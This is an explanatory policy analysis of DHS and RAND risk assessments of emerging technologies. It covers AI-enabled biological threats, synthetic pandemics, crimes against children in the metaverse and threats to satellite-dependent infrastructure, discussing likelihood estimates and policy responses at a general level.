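The agencies could describe the uses of AI and suggest precautions, but they could not show which risks to address first. Only one assessment estimated how likely its risks were. Agencies blamed the short deadline, the fast pace of change in AI and a lack of data. GAO also blamed DHS, which had not asked agencies in its original guidance to estimate likelihood, assess the overall level of risk, or say which risk each precaution was meant to reduce.

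Gerstein and Leidy's method should help with part of this, because rating threat, vulnerability and consequence covers both likelihood and impact. But a general statement that attackers will become more numerous and more capable is not enough for an official to decide whether to spend money on the grid or on hospitals.

DHS improved its template in August 2024 by adding more detail on threats and consequences and allowing for percentages or rankings. GAO found that the new version still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. In December 2024, GAO recommended that DHS fix these gaps quickly and share the new guidance with every agency responsible for a sector. DHS agreed and set a completion date of March 31, 2025.

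DHS missed that date. President Trump revoked the order requiring the assessments in January 2025. A second order that March led to a review of federal infrastructure policy, and DHS paused related work during the review. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in 2026. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by March 31, 2027, two years later than it had first promised.

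## What did the reports on synthetic pandemics, the metaverse and space find?

Gerstein and his co-authors expected both biotechnology and metaverse technology to become easier to obtain over the coming decade, much as they did with AI. In both cases, it was harder to judge how much additional harm would follow. The space report instead starts from the fact that infrastructure operators already depend on satellites.

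### Synthetic pandemics

In their report on engineered viruses, Gerstein, Bianca Espinosa and Erin Leidy forecast that over ten years more potential terrorists would gain access to synthetic biology, the field in which scientists design and build biological parts and organisms. The Sociable quotes them as saying that equipment is plentiful and affordable, and that high school students now use techniques that were state of the art a decade earlier. The site's commentary is conspiratorial, so the wording of its quotations may not be exact.

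Wider access means more people could try to start a pandemic, but they would still have to make a pathogen and carry out an attack with it. Gerstein and his colleagues assume that both steps take some skill. The pathogen would then have to keep spreading from person to person, which is largely outside the attacker's control.

The report on synthetic pandemics judged that skilled individuals, groups and countries would be "very likely" to succeed in making a pathogen that can pass between people. This strong claim depends heavily on what "skilled" means. A student who can follow a routine procedure is not skilled in this sense, and a forecast that more people will have access to biotechnology does not show how many of them will become skilled.

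Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that ten skilled groups each have a 50 percent chance of making a suitable pathogen, a 20 percent chance of then managing an attack, and a 10 percent chance that the attack leads to a pandemic. The expected number of pandemics is

10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1

Ten more groups, unskilled and each with only a 10 percent chance of making the pathogen but the same chances afterward, would add 0.02 to the total, so doubling the number of groups would raise the risk by only a fifth. If better tools later gave the newcomers the same 50 percent chance as the others, the total would be 0.2, double the original risk. The number of people with access can therefore be a poor measure of the danger, and a tool that replaces skill can raise the risk more than one that only attracts new people to the field.

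The last hurdle is the most uncertain because a pathogen's transmissibility (how easily it spreads) and virulence (how severely it harms the people it infects) can both change after release. An engineered pathogen could severely harm the first people it infected and then fail to spread. Gerstein and his colleagues therefore consider the risks of synthetic and natural pandemics similar, except at the start, when people close to the release could receive overwhelming doses, fall ill sooner and die at higher rates. After that, an engineered pandemic might be no worse than COVID-19.

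This uncertainty offers little reassurance, because the pathogen could also become more transmissible or more virulent. The uncertainty may deter a government that wants a weapon it can control, but it would not deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Gerstein and his colleagues also ask whether an attacker would want mass death, public fear, or a period of global weakness to exploit. An attack that infected one city and then died out would not be a pandemic, but it could easily cause public fear, and DHS would still have to deal with a disaster.

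The Sociable's account includes no policy recommendations from the report, but the comparison between synthetic and natural pandemics fairly clearly implies that most of the preparation for one, such as disease surveillance and hospital capacity, is useful for the other. The exception is the initial release, where early detection could get treatment to people who had received very high doses. Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, reported that officials in the Directorate thought emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents. That is consistent with the report's reasoning, although the officials could have reached the same view without it.

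#### What AI has changed

The passages in The Sociable explain wider access by cheaper equipment and the spread of knowledge, without mentioning AI. By 2026, the debate centered on AI. In August, scientists' use of AI to create viruses not found in nature alarmed biosafety experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *New AI-generated viruses spark biosafety fears* (2026). People had manipulated the genes of natural viruses for years, but designing entirely new ones raised new safety concerns. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Guerra (2026) argued for building several layers of defense before anyone demonstrates an effective AI-enabled weapon.

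There is also some evidence of interest from possible attackers. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, describes five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Asking for this help does not show that a user could do the work, and people hide their location for many reasons. But these cases are more direct evidence of the threat than general figures on the number of biology students or the price of equipment.

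AI could lower some hurdles more than others. A model that teaches and troubleshoots could help more of the people with access gain the necessary skill, the change that doubled the risk in the invented example. It would do less to help them carry out an attack. At the final hurdle, someone who could create a new virus might still be unable to predict how it would spread through a human population. If design tools could predict this well, much of the uncertainty behind the 2024 conclusion would disappear, and DHS would need a new assessment.

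Legal barriers seem weak, too. The Belfer Center, a policy research institute at Harvard, finds that safeguards on the most advanced AI models are mostly voluntary, and that screening orders for synthetic DNA is not mandatory across the whole private market. It also considers outbreak detection too reactive. In Gerstein's terms, few impediments limit availability, even though the possible consequences are far worse than for most products.

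Later RAND work gives more explicit recommendations. A RAND report from August 2026 sets out nine strategies aimed at the range of actors who could use AI to design and release a biological weapon. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report treats the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable if government, scientists, public health agencies and technology companies develop suitable safeguards. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2026) draws on a series of exercises about an AI-enabled virus. It proposes capabilities including monitoring the spread of dangerous technology, better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence work.

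Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy correctly expected more people to gain access, but cheaper equipment and better-educated students are no longer enough to explain the change. Their distinction between making a pathogen and causing a pandemic is still useful, because a new AI capability may make one step much easier while barely affecting another.

### The metaverse and crimes against children

In the metaverse report, Gerstein asks how immersive online worlds could affect digital crimes against children, which already harm many victims and their families. He covers AI systems, immersive technologies, and the digital technologies that support them. He forecasts cheaper, more capable products and few legal barriers, but this forecast covers only the supply of these technologies.

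It is much less certain that people will want to spend time in the metaverse. Gerstein places it at an inflection point and leaves open how large it will become and whether it will ever compete directly with the physical world. Headsets and software could become cheap and common even if few people use the virtual worlds. The number of children in those worlds matters more to an offender looking for them than the quality of the graphics.

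The main danger is that offenders will use these worlds to find, lure and exploit children. Gerstein concludes that the potential for such crimes will probably grow with the metaverse. He is also concerned that companies still market the platforms aggressively to children despite known vulnerabilities.

According to Gerstein, criminal law also lacks clear definitions of an attack in the metaverse like those for the physical world, which makes it harder to investigate and prosecute people who misuse the technology. RAND's summary does not recommend a remedy, but clearer definitions are an obvious candidate. Legislators could adopt them without restricting the technology, so Gerstein could still be right that its development will face few impediments, even if offenders faced more legal risk.

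#### Measuring the added risk

Because the platforms overlap, as Gerstein describes, the metaverse's share of these crimes depends on how investigators count them. Suppose they record 1,000 cases. In 300 of them the offender used a virtual world, and in 250 of those also an ordinary messaging app or social network. The metaverse's share is 5 percent if investigators count only the 50 cases confined to virtual worlds, and 30 percent if they count every case that involved one.

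DHS needs to know the added risk, meaning how many crimes would not have happened without the metaverse, and neither figure measures this. The metaverse added no cases if all 300 offenders would have found the same victims through ordinary apps, and 300 if none of them would have. Even a perfect record of which platforms offenders used would not show how many cases it added.

Better data could still narrow the range. Police could record where an offender first contacted a child, which would at least distinguish crimes that began in a virtual world from those in which the offender used one later. Researchers could also compare cases before and after a popular platform admits younger users or introduces age checks. These comparisons would be rough, since a platform that improves its reporting tools may appear to have more crime because more children report it.

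The metaverse might also change how much harm each case does. *Contextualising Online Harms in the Metaverse*, an academic study of children's experiences in virtual reality, notes that designers deliberately blur the boundary between digital and physical experience. The same kind of abuse could therefore be more distressing in a headset than on a phone. If so, the metaverse could increase total harm without creating more victims, and an assessment that counts only cases would miss the increase.

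Another option is to rank the crimes without estimating their number. Melis and Monaro, in the Journal of Metaverse, describe a study in which experts rated metaverse crimes on four dimensions: severity, frequency, ease of execution, and ease of developing measures to prevent or detect them or make them unprofitable. Sexual offenses such as child grooming and crimes against people such as harassment were among the ten highest risks across all the dimensions, while property crimes ranked relatively low. This supports Gerstein's decision to focus on children and gives officials a reason to start with grooming rather than crimes like the theft of virtual goods. However, the ranking only compares crimes within the metaverse, so officials can't use it to judge whether a child is in more danger there than on an ordinary social network.

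*Contextualising Online Harms in the Metaverse*, which draws on work from 2024, describes the metaverse as underrepresented in studies of cybercrime. This lack of research makes Gerstein's forecast difficult to test. The forecast also depends on the metaverse growing, so it would not be wrong if the metaverse shrank. A rise in reported crimes would not necessarily confirm it, because ordinary platforms might be responsible.

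### Space and critical infrastructure

Gerstein was the guest on Steve Gruber's segment about the space report, so he very probably wrote it or led the work. The segment's listing doesn't include any co-authors or findings. Other studies, several of them for DHS, show what an assessment of this subject has to cover.

New Space Economy's *A Compendium of RAND Space-Related Publications 2024 to 2026* lists communications, navigation, weather forecasting, disaster response, financial networks and logistics among the services that satellites support. Some of this dependence is easy to overlook. Navigation satellites broadcast precise time signals, which receivers use to calculate their position, but telephone networks, banks and power companies also use the signals to synchronize their equipment.

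CISA's *Space Systems and Services* refers to growing cyber, kinetic and energy threats (roughly, hacking, physical strikes, and damaging beams or signals). It also includes a projection that the space economy will be worth $1.4 trillion by 2030. As that economy grows, private companies own more of the satellites. According to CSIS's *How Can the U.S. Government Safeguard Commercial Satellites from Threats?*, this makes it harder for the government to decide how to protect them, although several agencies already have tools for doing so.

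Via Satellite's *It's Unanimous* points out that large commercial constellations also give attackers more ways in. Yet having many satellites can make a service more resilient, because losing one among thousands may hardly matter. This helps most against attacks that destroy satellites individually, and much less if all the satellites run the same software and a hacker finds a flaw in it.

#### How long would an outage last?

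An earlier RAND study for DHS examined threats to GPS, the US navigation system, as part of the response to a mandate from Congress, and was skeptical of the worst predictions. According to Breaking Defense (2021), the study found that plausible threats would last "days at most" and that most would affect only a limited area. The researchers also thought it nearly impossible to determine accurately how likely each method of attacking GPS was to succeed. This is a serious problem for any method that has to rate vulnerability, including Gerstein's.

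A short outage can still do harm. A telephone network whose backup clocks keep accurate enough time for 24 hours would be undamaged by a six-hour loss of the satellite signal, but a three-day loss would leave it without reliable timing for two days. The danger of an outage lasting "days at most" therefore depends on how good an operator's backups are. An analyst can inspect those backups even if nobody can estimate the probability of an attack.

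Another RAND study, sponsored by CISA, considered a nuclear explosion at high altitude. HSToday reported in *RAND: High-Altitude Nuclear Explosion Could Disable 20% of LEO Satellites* that the explosion could disable a fifth of the satellites in low Earth orbit, and that no practical shielding exists against neutrons and gamma rays. Operators could not replace satellites damaged by electrons until the radiation had fallen to safe levels. Market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because protecting satellites against nuclear weapons costs more than their owners have reason to spend.

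These findings are compatible with the earlier study, because GPS satellites orbit far above the large commercial constellations and a rare nuclear attack differs greatly from signal jamming around an airport. But the findings show that a single risk rating for "space" would be of little use, since a water company that needs accurate time and a rural hospital that needs satellite internet could face completely different outages.

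The space report's general premise looks sound in 2026. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes how private investment is transforming launch and communications, and how satellites, debris and geopolitical competition have increased dramatically. More services will probably depend on space as it becomes more crowded.

Space was still not one of the US government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors in spring 2026, although Steve Casapulla, a senior CISA official, told Via Satellite that "space-based assets are part of the nation’s critical infrastructure." Making space a separate sector could give one agency clear responsibility for assessing it. But much of the damage from an outage would occur in existing sectors such as communications and finance, whose operators would still have to install their own backups.

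### What drives each conclusion

For each of the five reports, the table lists the main source of risk and the question that most affects how serious that risk will be. The entry for space is inferred from the report's subject and related research.

| Report | Main source of risk | Largest open question |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Demand, as operators adopt AI and more people learn to misuse it | How capable AI will become |
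| Drone swarms | Demand and accessibility, as drones spread into more uses | Whether attackers will need swarms |
| Synthetic pandemics | Accessibility, as more people can use biotechnology | Whether an engineered pathogen would keep spreading |
| Metaverse | Demand, as more children and offenders use virtual worlds | How many crimes would not have happened elsewhere |
| Space | Infrastructure's dependence on satellites | How long services would be unavailable |

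Gerstein and his colleagues worry mostly about ordinary people and organizations getting hold of technology that already works, and technical maturity is not the main source of risk in any of the five. The important exception is the forecast that AI would stay narrow, which depends directly on technical progress.

These differences affect what DHS can do. Accessibility drives the risk from engineered pathogens, so controls on suppliers can help if they cover the whole market. DHS has little influence over how many people want to visit virtual worlds, but it can help investigators pursue the offenders who use them. The best protection against satellite failures may be on the ground. A backup clock works whether a hacker, a collision or a solar storm has cut off the signal, so a utility can justify buying one without knowing which is most likely.
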